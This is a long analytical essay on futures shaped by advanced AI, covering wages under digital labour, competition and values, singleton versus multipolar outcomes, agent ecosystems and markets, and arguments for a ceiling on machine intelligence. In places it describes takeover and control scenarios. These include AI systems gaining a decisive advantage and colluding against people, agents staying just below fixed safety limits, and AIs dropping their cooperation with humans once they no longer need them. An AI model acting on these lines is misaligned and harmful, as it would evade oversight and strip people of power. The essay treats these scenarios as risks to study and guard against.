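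Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* quotes Hanson's formula for where the wage settles. In symbols,

c = h + T/n + e,

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training a worker for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is a small extra payment that keeps at least two kinds of worker competing. Suppose that the hardware costs $1,500 a year, that training costs $5 million a year across 10,000 copies, and that the extra payment is $100. Then c is $2,100. A person who does the same work as one copy can earn no more than that, because an employer would otherwise rent the copy. If food and shelter cost $5,000 a year, the person can't live on the wage.

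But c depends on the market as well as on technology. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge high rents, which keeps up the price of digital labour and therefore the human wage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that wages might hold steady or even rise for a time if technology makes labour productive enough, but that in the long run land and energy will become the limiting resources and human wages will fall below subsistence. The fall might also be sudden. In the model in *AGI Scenarios*, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, then drop sharply even though some tasks still require people.

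The limit also does not apply to work that customers want only from a human. The economist Tyler Cowen, cited in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, expects the very rich to employ many people as companions, coaches and personal servants. These jobs could support wages if the rich spend enough of their income on them.

Owners of capital do very well in the same economy. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) assumes that computer prices halve every two years. In its model, world output doubles every 16 years without machine intelligence and every 18 months with it, while wages fall as fast as computer prices. Someone who earns $40,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments when this phase begins would earn only $1,250 in wages ten years later, which would leave a person with no other income destitute. The investment income would have grown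 to about $900,000, provided that the owner had kept the same fraction of the world's capital.

Averages would therefore be misleading. A post on the economics site Econlib describes a future in which humans live well above subsistence while a far larger number of intelligent machines earn only enough to keep running. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to expect their descendants to be "a rich but marginalized lineage". He advised people to trade some of their future wages for shares while they could, and governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban the technology. Bostrom adds that if each new mind receives a share from a common pool, the digital population will probably grow until resources run short, but this need not happen if makers have to provide for the minds they create.

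Whether the copies would be miserable depends on what they want, which Hanson expects selection to change. The lineages that spread would be those that work hard for little pay and invest their earnings in more copies. They might regard the end of one copy as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party. He does not expect them to become as poor as possible, since some leisure makes a worker more productive, but anything that did not earn back its cost would disappear.

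### What competition does to values

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the general form of this worry in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Suppose scientists compete for funding, and one gains an edge by spending less time on research and more on grant applications. The others have to do the same or lose their funding. In the end everyone's chances are the same as before, but less research gets done. Alexander argues that competition will erode every value that people can trade for an advantage in the same way. Physical limits, spare resources and agreements slow the process, but technology can weaken all three. Bostrom describes the extreme case as a "Disneyland" without children, an economy full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

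Alexander's remedy is a singleton. As the blogger Sean Goedecke summarises the argument, a walled city that protects its values will eventually fall to neighbours who care only about power, so the wall has to enclose everything. On this view, rivalry between several powers looks like the main danger, because nobody can stop the competition.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the result changes if agents are 95% selfish instead of entirely so. That describes people well today, but selection could gradually eliminate the remaining 5%. Suppose one lineage reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another gives away 5% of its gains and grows by 9.5%. If they start out equal, the generous lineage has 39% of the total after a century and about 1% after a thousand years. It still grows in absolute terms until resources run out, so generosity can survive for a long time if nobody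 attacks the generous lineage.

Millidge's keynote makes the bolder claim that competition created human values. Friendship makes people reliable partners, anger makes them punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to useful discoveries. Even harsh competition can preserve variety. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet they are enormously diverse, partly because others benefit from specialising against any very successful species. Millidge concedes that plankton have no values, so the example supports only the point about variety. He gives six conditions under which he would expect competition to produce values that people recognise.

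| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | Gaps in capability may be far larger than among people |
| Gains from cooperation | Trade pays better than fighting | Systems with one narrow goal have less to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values are defences against it | Systems that can read one another's internal states may make cheating impossible |
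| Memory and reputation | Repeated dealings reward good conduct | Long lives and reliable memories would help |
| Good communication | Diplomacy depends on it | Systems could exchange thoughts directly, or merge |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "do not steal" because they cannot calculate every case | Systems might calculate each time whether stealing pays |

Game theory supports the condition about memory and reputation. In a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating always scores higher. Suppose instead that the players meet again with probability d after each round, and that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. Cooperating then yields an expected total of 3/(1 − d) points and cheating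 yields 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation scores at least as well whenever d is at least one half. AI systems that expected to deal with each other for centuries would easily exceed this threshold.

The calculation assumes that the victim survives and can retaliate. A cheater strong enough to disable the victim faces no retaliation in later rounds. Equal power is therefore the most important of the six conditions, and the one AI systems and humans are least likely to meet. AI systems might develop trust, honour and even affection among themselves without extending any of it to people. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's talk, a commenter defending his position concedes that cooperation need not involve humans.

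Another commenter there distinguishes caring about a friend for their own sake from behaving like a friend because it is useful. Evolution gave people the first kind of motive, which persists even when it stops being useful. A capable AI system would need only the second kind, and could drop it as easily as a person switches to a better calendar. The objection is strong because Millidge's own condition about limited computing power implies that the smartest systems would have the least use for fixed moral rules. It is weaker against systems whose developers gave them good values before the competition began, although those values would still have to survive the competition.

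### Whether rivalry would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer than one. They suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. A singleton would then have a 10% chance of being aligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and people might survive by joining a coalition with them.

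How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems people need as allies. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, but the chance that at least three are aligned is only 7%, which is lower than the chance that a singleton is aligned. If people need three in every ten systems to be aligned, their chance falls towards zero as the number of systems grows. The systems also may not be independent. If their developers use similar methods, the same mistake could misalign all of them.

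Millidge gives a better reason to prefer several powers, which is that developers could learn from failure. He doubts that researchers in 2015 could have worked out how to align GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without seeing it or its predecessors. After years of trial and error, researchers aligned it reasonably well. With many systems, developers could keep learning this way, because better systems would soon follow a flawed one. Other systems could also contain the flawed one, as Wu argued, though Millidge thinks this might fail if attack were far easier than defence.

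*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, lists several more dangers of concentrating power. A project that expects to rule the world would attract ruthless people and reward them for reaching the top. Fewer outsiders would be looking for flaws or deception in its AI. Rivals might also attack the project before it could finish.

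The same essay also lists dangers of having several powers. Many actors might obtain the means to make biological weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, and any of the powers might try to take over at any time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about war, because people could die in a conflict between AI systems even if many of the systems were benevolent. Their preference for several powers depends on lasting wars being rare, which they do not try to show.

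Precautions can also work against each other. Millidge points out that good defences against a misaligned AI system also prevent an aligned one from disarming its misaligned rivals. Anyone who thinks a singleton would probably be bad has a reason to join the race even without hope of winning, because a close follower leaves the leader less time to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The usual argument for racing is to gain that advantage oneself, but racing to deny it to others would encourage the same haste.

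People could also lose their influence without a war. Once their labour had little value, their influence would depend on their property and on the willingness of much more capable systems to respect it. Hanson thought these systems might well do so. He argued that short people do not kill tall people and take their belongings partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He therefore recommended letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, since violence is more common between groups that live apart. But integration requires regular dealings between the groups, and there would be few if humans were a small class of owners who did not work and who thought far more slowly than everyone around them.

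## The case for an interdependent ecosystem of AI systems

An ecosystem needs no treaty or coalition to hold back a leader, because no agent in it could reach a decisive strategic advantage. Its agents also depend on one another. Takahashi compares such an ecosystem to the Internet and the power grid, which people rely on too heavily to switch off.

Interdependence and safety from domination don't always occur together. A set of well-defended fortresses might be safe from domination without trading at all. If every firm depended on one supplier of electricity, that supplier could dictate to them all. Dependence restrains an agent only if harming its partners would harm the agent too and it can't easily replace them. Dependence therefore explains why the members of an ecosystem stay connected, but physical and informational limits, such as the difficulty of predicting many opponents at once,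 have to explain why none of them could dominate.

### How the network forms

Takahashi's argument begins with the premise that a machine is worth more the longer it can act without instructions. A purchasing program that needs approval for every order saves a clerk some typing, while one that can run alone for a month replaces the clerk. Firms will therefore pay for more autonomy as long as the technical and economic costs stay reasonable. Once highly autonomous systems exist, he expects them to spread to virtually every part of society.

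Much human activity already runs over computer networks, so people soon rely on the AI agents that take over that activity. The agents rely on people in turn, for example to build and power their hardware. They also rely on one another, since an agent that buys goods needs other agents to handle payment and delivery. Each agent might still have an off switch, but switching them all off at once would stop everything that runs on the network, much like cutting off a country's electricity.

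The network also becomes hard to predict, because either the agents or the connections between them are complicated. Even someone who understood every agent perfectly might not be able to predict what they would do together.

An ecosystem of AIs does not require superhuman intelligence, and Takahashi allows for three versions. In the sub-human version, machines run themselves but are less capable than people, who would presumably still handle unusual cases. This version counts as an ecosystem only if the test is autonomy rather than ability. In the human-level version, agents could do most jobs, so they would need people less. In the superhuman version, agents surpass people but still cannot dominate one another.

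Takahashi assumes that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Both assumptions favour an ecosystem. If a leader could keep its inventions to itself, one agent might still rule the others even if they became interdependent.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that general ability doesn't require the single, all-capable machine usually pictured as a singleton. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Translation is his main example. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, law and chemistry, but its job ends when the text is finished. Making it better and more efficient would concentrate its computing power on translation and would not give it plans for the world.

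The collection becomes general because it can add services. It first tries to match a new request to an existing service. If nothing fits, it passes the request to services that develop other services. These work out what the client wants, propose designs and test them. If they also lack a suitable method, the request goes to services that do AI research, which are slower and use more resources. The collection can therefore learn to do anything a single general agent could learn.

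AI services could produce an intelligence explosion by automating AI research one task at a time. Each improvement would speed up the next, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks this is the most direct route, because a self-improving agent would need the same research skills in one system. He also thinks such an agent would add little to a world that already had the services. Still, he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to and the services would make it easier.

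Drexler's model shows that advanced capability can exist without a single mind in charge of it, but who would hold power remains an open question. One company could own every service, including those that develop new ones, and could then have a decisive strategic advantage even if none of its programs was a general agent. Drexler regards automated research as compatible with either strong or weak centralisation.

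A market with many owners is closer to what Takahashi has in mind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do everything people routinely do, although no single agent can do all of it. In the paper's example, a client wants a financial report that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. Agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures and agent D to run the analysis, and then writes the summary.

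Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists that are good enough. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find and use one another's skills. The network's ability might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. This change might go unnoticed at first, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems their members cannot solve alone, and for clusters that form stable, heavily used connections.

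One premise of the argument for an ecosystem, that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, is out of date. Leading models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents have less need to work together when each can do more alone, so the argument now depends more on cost and on information that only some agents have.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the whole economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come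 from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results.

They find the same pattern inside individual models. In an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the models' written reasoning contained debates between different points of view. Strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational without being told to.

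This is good evidence that several perspectives help with reasoning, but weak evidence for an ecosystem, because the perspectives all belong to one model with one owner. A model that can hold the whole debate internally also has less need of partners. The history is weak evidence for a similar reason. The social organisation that made humans intelligent also let one species dominate all the others, so a singleton could itself be a society.

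### A supply chain with four owners

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory sell bottled drinks, and each uses an AI agent to manage its stock. The shop's agent has information about the local customers, the wholesaler's about the warehouses, the distributor's about the lorries and the factory's about the machines. The agents save money, so the firms stop employing people to place orders. After a few years, none of the firms can quickly return to ordering without an agent. If the wholesaler's agent fails, the shop runs out of drinks and the distributor stops receiving orders.

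Each agent follows a sensible rule. It replaces what it has just sold, then adjusts its order to keep one week's sales in stock. Customers have been buying 100 crates a week and now start buying 110.

| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
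| Factory makes | 100 | 260 | 0 |

The shop orders 110 crates to replace its sales and 10 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler takes this order for 120 as its new level of sales, so it orders 140. The increase doubles at each stage. A lasting 10% rise in demand makes the factory more than double its output and then stop completely, although no agent has malfunctioned. If the factory's agent also cancels its orders for glass, the disruption spreads to firms outside the chain.

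Economists call this the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as stock managers, measures it by comparing how much demand varies at neighbouring stages of a supply chain. Sharing information reduces the effect. If every agent could see the shop's sales and based its stock on them, the factory would make 150 crates in the first week and 110 in the second. In Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiment, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes, people who could see one another's stock caused smaller swings, though the swings did not disappear.

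That experiment used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise with the same four stages. Language models now play it too. According to the review of earlier work in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), they make the typical human mistake of paying too little attention to goods already on the way, so they order the same goods again. Letting the agents negotiate can reduce the swings. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that agents can also order differently from one run to the next, even when customer demand and stock levels are the same. A chain of such agents could therefore produce swings even when demand does not change.

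### Agents in markets and social networks

Larger experiments give some idea of how agents with different owners deal with one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market that, in its larger version, had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. In the restaurant version, a customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's score was the meal's value minus its price, and a meal had no value unless it met every requirement. Customers' agents did not know which restaurants were suitable or what they charged, so they had to ask.

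When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Ordinary keyword search gave worse results, especially with longer lists of options. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made the advantage of replying quickly 10 to 30 times as large as that of offering good quality. Bansal and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, so newer ones may choose better. The experiment still shows that agents can uncover scattered private information by talking, and that a market full of them can reward businesses for replying quickly rather than for offering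 good quality.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents negotiated for a week without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

In two of three other versions of the market, Anthropic gave each person an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average.

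A more capable agent therefore gained an advantage but was far from having control, as expected in a market where the other side can refuse to trade. Still, unnoticed losses of a few dollars could add up to a large transfer of wealth over billions of transactions. The agents all ran on models from one company, so what looked like an ecosystem depended on a single developer.

The largest gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined the site's first eight months and found only about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Activity and popularity followed many of the statistical patterns found in human communities.

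Agents can produce statistics similar to those of human networks without forming similar relationships. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looked for sustained, two-way conversation and concluded that the agents were either producing a thin imitation of human exchange or socialising in some very different way. It is also unclear how many of the posts come from people. Moltbook is a poor test of interdependence in any case, because an agent there loses little if the others disappear. The supply chain experiments are smaller but more relevant, because each agent's results depend on what the others do.

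### Could one coordinator absorb the others?

An agent that already directs several others might learn to do their work itself, which would save the effort of explaining tasks and checking results. The ecosystem would then shrink towards a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives this objection some support. It compared single agents with teams that had the same total number of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per trial. On a measure of how much errors multiply, a single agent scored 1.0 and the teams scored between 4.4 and 17.2, depending on how they were organised. In teams of more than three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left to work well.

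The comparison weakens the case for an ecosystem less than it seems to, because separate firms do not share a fixed budget. Each firm pays for its own computing power, so a new firm adds to the total. But the result suggests that dividing up work must bring enough benefit to make up for the extra errors.

Specialisation is one such benefit. Suppose that a general agent could earn $100 an hour designing drugs, while a specialist checks invoices for $1 an hour. The general agent should hire the specialist even if it could check invoices better itself, because its own time is worth far more. The argument weakens if the general agent can run a second copy of itself for $2 an hour. Using the copy costs only $1 an hour more than hiring the specialist, and saving that dollar may not justify the trouble of dealing with an outsider. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper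 even if the best models become much cheaper, but a slight saving might not justify that trouble either.

Specialisation is a reason to have many different systems, but a single coordinator can own them all.

Local knowledge is a better reason for separate owners. The wholesaler's agent knows the lowest price its firm would accept, but the coordinator can't rely on asking for it, because an honest answer would cost the wholesaler money. Some of what the agent knows also changes too quickly to be worth reporting. Information stays dispersed largely because the firms have different owners. The coordinator could get around this by buying the wholesaler, but it would then need to buy the distributor, the factory and so on, and would have to find the money and persuade each owner to sell.

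These replies explain why a coordinator would often prefer to trade with other agents, but they don't show that it couldn't take over if it had enough money or force. A coordinator that decided which agents received work could also control them while leaving them formally independent, much as a dominant online marketplace can control its sellers. To reduce this danger, Tomašev and colleagues recommend limits on how much power and computing capacity any one coordinator, owner or group of agents can accumulate, with taxes on those that accumulate too much. But if a market needs such limits to prevent domination, it is closer to the multipolar outcome than to a true ecosystem.

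### Benefits and dangers

An ecosystem's greatest benefit is that its parts can check one another. Drexler points out that developers can test a service separately, compare several proposals for the same job and have independent systems look for flaws. Tomašev and colleagues add that transactions between agents can be recorded and regulated, whereas the reasoning inside a single powerful mind may be opaque. Evans and colleagues want institutions to do most of this checking. A court functions because judges and lawyers have defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour ministry's AI could have the role of auditing a company's hiring system.

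The checks fail if the agents collude against everyone else. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Competition can also discourage safety. A careful agent is slower and more expensive, so customers may choose a reckless one unless they can recognise and reward the difference. When something goes wrong, responsibility may be spread across so many agents and owners that nobody is held accountable.

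Tomašev and colleagues propose many safeguards that would have to work together. Every agent would have a verified owner and might have to deposit money that it would lose for bad conduct. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading when activity became abnormal. In the drinks example, a circuit breaker could stop the order for 180 crates until someone compared it with the shop's sales. Capable agents might learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so the exact limits would have to be secret and change over time. People could approve the most important actions but might not keep up with the requests.

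The safeguards also need some central infrastructure, and whoever took control of it could disable them or turn them against other agents. The safeguards would be easiest to impose in a market that designers had sealed off from the rest of the economy, but sealing it off would remove much of its value, because an agent market is useful for its effects on the real world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats agents joining the existing human economy as the default.

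The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa assumes that people will probably be unable to control superintelligence. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, he therefore calls for research on how humanity could survive alongside it. He wants people to build decentralised societies so that no single AI can rule them, but he doesn't assume that a society of AIs would be peaceful. Drawing on his 2019 paper about peacekeeping among AI systems, he argues that AIs would have to adjust their goals to avoid critical conflicts. Resource shortages could destabilise their society, and so could excessive caution, because AIs might lack the human tendency to assume that things will carry on as normal.

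Yamakawa turned these ideas into a manifesto in June 2025. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, an account of a meeting in Tokyo the following month, lists the manifesto's four proposals. Developers would guide AI systems towards forming their own ethical rules that favour humanity. Healthy AIs would monitor and control rogue ones, forming an "AI immune system". A treaty would commit people and AIs to defend each other. Resilient, decentralised human organisations would earn the AIs' trust and help manage a gradual move from human to AI leadership. Participants hoped for many AIs with different values, like the "eight million gods" of Shinto.

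The immune system could stop an isolated rogue AI, but not if most of the AIs shared the same flaw. The treaty has a deeper problem, because people who cannot control superintelligence cannot enforce a treaty against it either. The AIs would need their own reasons to keep it.

Mutual dependence might supply those reasons for a while. AI systems need people to run chip factories and repair power lines, so harming those people would harm the AIs too. But that need shrinks as machines take over physical work, while people's need for the machines grows. The AIs in an ecosystem could therefore still depend on one another after they had stopped depending on humans. When someone at the Tokyo meeting asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa answered that living societies had, over long periods, developed robustness and redundancy that AIs could use as a reference. That would give AIs a reason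 to study humanity, but they may have no need to preserve it after they had learned from it.

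## The case for a ceiling on machine intelligence

The cases for a single dominant power, a balance between rivals and an ecosystem of AIs all assume that machines will become very capable. The claim that AI will reach a limit could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ceiling | Machines can never match the range of things that people do unaided | A machine that does most human work without supervision |
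| Human-level stall | Machines reach roughly human level and then hardly improve | Continued progress beyond the best people in many fields |
| Distant limit | An intelligence explosion happens, then stops far above human level | Growth past every known physical limit |
| Falling usefulness | Machines keep getting more intelligent, but each gain changes the world less | Large economic or military effects soon after each gain |

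Only the strict ceiling matches Takahashi's ceiling outcome. The other three allow for a world full of autonomous machines.

### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow, let alone that of a person. Their argument, slightly simplified, has five premises:

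1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. The brain, like turbulence, is a complex system. What happens next in such a system can depend on much more than the last step or two, and averages lose information that matters. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they see a mathematical obstacle that faster chips would not remove. Overcoming it would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and they compare the hope of AGI to the hope of a perpetual motion machine.

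They then rule out an intelligence explosion. They argue that a self-improving machine would need human help in its early stages, so it would have to persuade people to cooperate with complicated plans. Only an AGI could do that, and they hold that AGI is impossible. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

Several years before the book appeared, Takahashi argued that physics does not forbid a machine equivalent of the brain. If the mind is physical, a system that performed the same computations as the brain's neural connections would have the same abilities, and known energy limits allow a device that computes as much as a brain does. He leaves open whether anyone could develop one at a realistic cost. This argument does not fully answer Landgrebe and Smith, who agree about the physics but deny that anyone could write down the necessary model. Takahashi also describes a second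 route, which is a stronger objection to their view. People who could not design a human-level machine by hand might still design one that improves its own structure. They would not need a model that predicted the result, just as evolution produced the brain without one.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, disputes several of the premises. He objects that the fourth holds at most for the mathematical methods now in use. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no other method could work. Their main textbook source on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

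The third premise sets a stricter requirement than AGI has to meet. A weather model can produce a realistic storm without predicting any actual storm. Similarly, an AI system does not have to predict what a particular brain would do next. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and the system only has to behave as some competent person might.

The second premise is the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process (reproducing its steps) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method that works). Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, for example. Most AI researchers want the results and can tolerate some errors. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers is useful even without a mathematical proof of safety.

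A different argument for a strict ceiling concerns motivation. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. Lindsay, who studies technology and international security, follows the philosopher John Haugeland in holding that computers "don't give a damn". Armed forces can automate their sensors, their predictions and many of their weapons, but people still have to judge what they are fighting for and what it is worth. Even if Lindsay is right that machines care about nothing, a machine could still act autonomously in pursuit of larger goals that someone had given it, just as a chess program plays to win without caring about chess.

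### The strict claim in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

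Mathematics has changed even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

Landgrebe and Smith call the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go a stunning achievement, but one limited to a setting that fixed rules determine completely. They could explain the mathematics in the same way, because a formal proof also follows fixed rules. They would find the freelance work harder to explain, because clients' requests do not.

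Even Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who reject forecasts of superintelligence, see mounting evidence that agents working alone can keep making progress on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They hold their view of agents' progress even though they point out that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines, and that the agents could have copied from the many small operating systems that students have written.

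The best evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

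These results fit together if the models are better at carrying out a project than at deciding what is worth doing. A freelance project usually begins with a client who knows what they want, whereas a researcher has to work out which results matter. No machine yet matches people across the whole range of their work, so the strict claim has not failed completely. But the evidence counts strongly against Landgrebe and Smith's version of it. Developers have produced broad abilities without emulating a brain, which the second premise rules out. The argument from complex systems also gives no reason to expect agents to improve so quickly at freelance work. If the test is autonomy rather than equality with people, machines have already passed it for many kinds of work.

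### Progress that slows near human level

One can expect human-level machines and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years but no runaway growth. He argued in 2017, as Landgrebe and Smith report, that people might not be intelligent enough to design a superintelligence, and that a program that reached human level would not automatically start to improve itself. The AI researcher Yann LeCun warned in 2015 that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential.

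In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest argument for a slowdown. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude greater than ours. Accelerating growth often ends early. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion.

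Thorstad expects each advance in AI to take longer than the last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Drug research, for example, has become less productive. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Using AI systems as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

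A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for an experiment. If AI cuts the 90 days to one hour, the project still takes about 10 days, so it is only about ten times as fast. Mines, chip factories and power stations also take time to build, and physical limits eventually make some improvements impossible.

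Thorstad's last reason is that computing power has grown much faster than the results it produces. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

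The chess example is less reassuring than it sounds, because linear progress can still produce overwhelming superiority, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of about ten to one, while a lead of 800 gives odds of about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each time.

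Thorstad is more convincing against Chalmers, who assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers supports this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

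These arguments place the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, as Thorstad intends, but they don't establish that progress will stop. Suppose capability rises by one unit in the first year, half a unit in the second, a third of a unit in the third, and so on. Growth slows every year, but capability eventually passes every level. Gaining the first ten units takes more than 12,000 years. Growth could be faster than this if AI adds researchers more quickly than the problems get harder, and whether it does would have to be measured.

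Thorstad's reasons also don't single out human level as the place where progress would stall. One reason to expect a stall there is that developers have trained AI largely on what people have written. Once a model has absorbed most of that, it has to learn anything further for itself. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk, describes this as a change from learning from the internet to learning by doing. A system that learns by doing has to wait for the results of its actions, and Narayanan notes that self-driving cars took decades.

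The time an AI must wait to find out whether its work is right varies by field. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for many years. Medical trials can take years to produce a result, and researchers have no quick test for which questions are worth asking. It is therefore much more plausible that AI will stall near human level in some fields than in all of them. The Remote Labor Index cannot settle whether AI will stall there, because its scores stop at 100% and it records only whether the work is at least as good as a professional's.

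### A limit far above human level

Hardly anyone disputes that machine intelligence has some physical limit. Takahashi notes that performance far beyond human level would take a large amount of energy on conventional digital computers. Chalmers concludes that speed and intelligence might rise as far as physics allows, which also implies a limit. But nobody has given a convincing estimate of where growth would stop.

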